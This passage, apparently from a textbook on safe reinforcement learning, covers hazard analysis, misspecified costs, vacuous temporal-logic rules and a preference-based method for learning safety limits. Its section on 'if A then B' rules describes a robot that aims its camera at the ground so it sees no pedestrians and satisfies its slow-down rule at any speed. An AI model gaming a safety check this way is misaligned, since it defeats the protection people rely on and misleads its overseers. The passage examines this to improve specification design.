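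Engineers first look for hazards, conditions in which an accident can happen, such as a robot driving too fast while it fails to recognise a pedestrian. They can work forwards by asking how each component could go wrong, or backwards from an accident to its possible causes. For the delivery robot, a backward analysis would include the brakes and the speed controller as well as the detector. The engineers might then add a bumper that cuts the power on contact, or a second sensor that does not rely on the camera. An accident would then require more things to go wrong at once, even though the detector is no more accurate.

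Another safeguard is to let the detector return no answer when a case is doubtful. Varshney and Alemzadeh call this a form of "safe fail", in which a person usually examines the case. They warn that a model's confidence is unreliable for inputs unlike its training examples, so unusual inputs should go to a person even if its confidence is high. A moving robot can't wait for a person's review and has to slow down or stop instead.

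According to the textbook, no method of hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard. Even a system with formally proved properties can have an accident if assumptions about the environment are false or the requirements are incomplete. Engineers therefore build a safety case that combines proofs with field trials and records of their design process.

### When the specification is wrong

If a designer forgets that a delivery robot can block wheelchair ramps, a robot that parks on one every day can have zero variance, an excellent CVaR and zero cost, and satisfy every formula. Such omissions are hard to avoid. Varshney and Alemzadeh consider it nearly impossible to list every outcome of a typical system that combines software and physical parts, let alone assign each one a cost.

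The definitions differ more when the designer remembers a harm but describes it badly. If the warehouse owner scores a crash as −500 instead of −5,000, the fast route's CVaR rises from 7.8 to 97.8. A limit on the number of crashes is unaffected because it doesn't depend on that score, but it treats a dented shelf and an injured worker alike unless the designer separates them. A limit on one harm can also push the agent towards another. For example, a robot that must avoid collisions on the pavement may move to the cycle lane if the limit doesn't count collisions there.

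A formula of the form "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so a system can satisfy it by keeping A false. A robot that points its camera at the ground reports no pedestrians and satisfies $\mathsf{G}(\text{reported}\to\text{slow})$ at any speed. If it can move its camera and gets more reward for faster deliveries, training may reinforce this behaviour. One of Goodall and Belardinelli's rules for the video game Seaquest requires a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A submarine that never picks up a diver also obeys this rule, so only the reward gives the agent a reason to attempt the rescue.

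### Learning the limit from human preferences

If people can't write down every harm, they may still recognise a bad run when they see one. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn the cost from people's comparisons of pairs of runs and from labels that mark each run as safe or unsafe. The standard approach, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that people prefer run 1 to run 2 with probability

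$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\hat C(\tau_1)-\hat C(\tau_2)}},$$

where $\hat C$ is the learned total cost.

A model that predicts costs can rank every run correctly and still get the average wrong. Suppose four runs have true costs of 0, 10, 20 and 90, and the average must not exceed 25. A model that predicts 0, 10, 20 and 40 ranks the runs correctly and places only the last one above 25. But its predicted average is 17.5, which is within the limit, while the true average is 30. Li and colleagues argue that such errors are common because one collision often leads to more, which gives a few runs very high costs.

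To fix this, they train the model to place unsafe runs a distance $\delta$ above the safety threshold instead of just above it. The table shows the true average costs of the resulting policies on three navigation tasks, with the return in brackets.

| Task and limit | True cost known | Standard preference model | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.70 (23.50) | 26.97 (24.26) | 18.50 (23.41) |
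| Push, 35 | 36.17 (4.77) | 41.85 (4.09) | 34.86 (3.20) |
| Button, 40 | 38.25 (8.96) | 50.78 (9.01) | 37.51 (8.73) |

The new method met all three limits and lost little return except on Push, but it needs a suitable starting value for $\delta$. A value of 0.1 left too much risk and 2 made the agent too cautious, so Li and colleagues started at 1 and adjusted $\delta$ during training to match the share of runs people labelled unsafe.

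They acknowledge that their method assumes human feedback has no noise or inconsistency. Real annotators disagree, as the crowdworkers for Safe RLHF did on about a third of their safety judgements. Annotators also can't penalise harm that a recording does not show, such as slow damage to a floor, and they may never see the rare run that matters most. With preference learning, people no longer have to describe every harm in advance, but the specification can still be wrong because of the choice of annotators, the runs they see or errors in the cost model, which nobody can read line by line.

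### Are explicit rules safer?

The best argument for formal specifications is that other people can inspect them. A regulator can read a formula and object to it, and a program can check whether two rules conflict or whether a rule is true of every possible run. After an accident, investigators can establish whether the machine broke a rule or no rule applied. An error in a learned cost function is much harder to find.

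Goodall and Belardinelli's paper contains a small example. In one grid world, an agent that enters a marked square must stay for one more step. The printed formula is

$$(\neg B \land \mathsf{X}B)\to \mathsf{X}B,$$

where $B$ means that the agent is on a marked square. The conclusion merely repeats part of the condition, so every run satisfies it. The intended conclusion was presumably $\mathsf{X}\mathsf{X}B$. The slip may be only in print, since the paper lists a four-state automaton for the rule, and a formula that is always true would not need one. A reader can find the error with a pencil, but a proof that the agent satisfies the printed formula would be correct and worthless.

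The argument against temporal-logic specifications is that a formula is explicit only down to its basic statements. "Pedestrian", for example, stands for the output of a learned detector, which is as hard to inspect as a learned cost. A short list of proved rules can also make people less watchful for hazards that the list omits. A formula cannot include harms that people recognise but have never managed to define, whereas a learned cost can.

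Explicit rules are therefore easier to correct, but they are safer only if someone checks them. Checking the delivery robot's rule means reading the formula, searching for runs that satisfy it even though the robot never slows for anyone, and testing the detector on people in dark coats.
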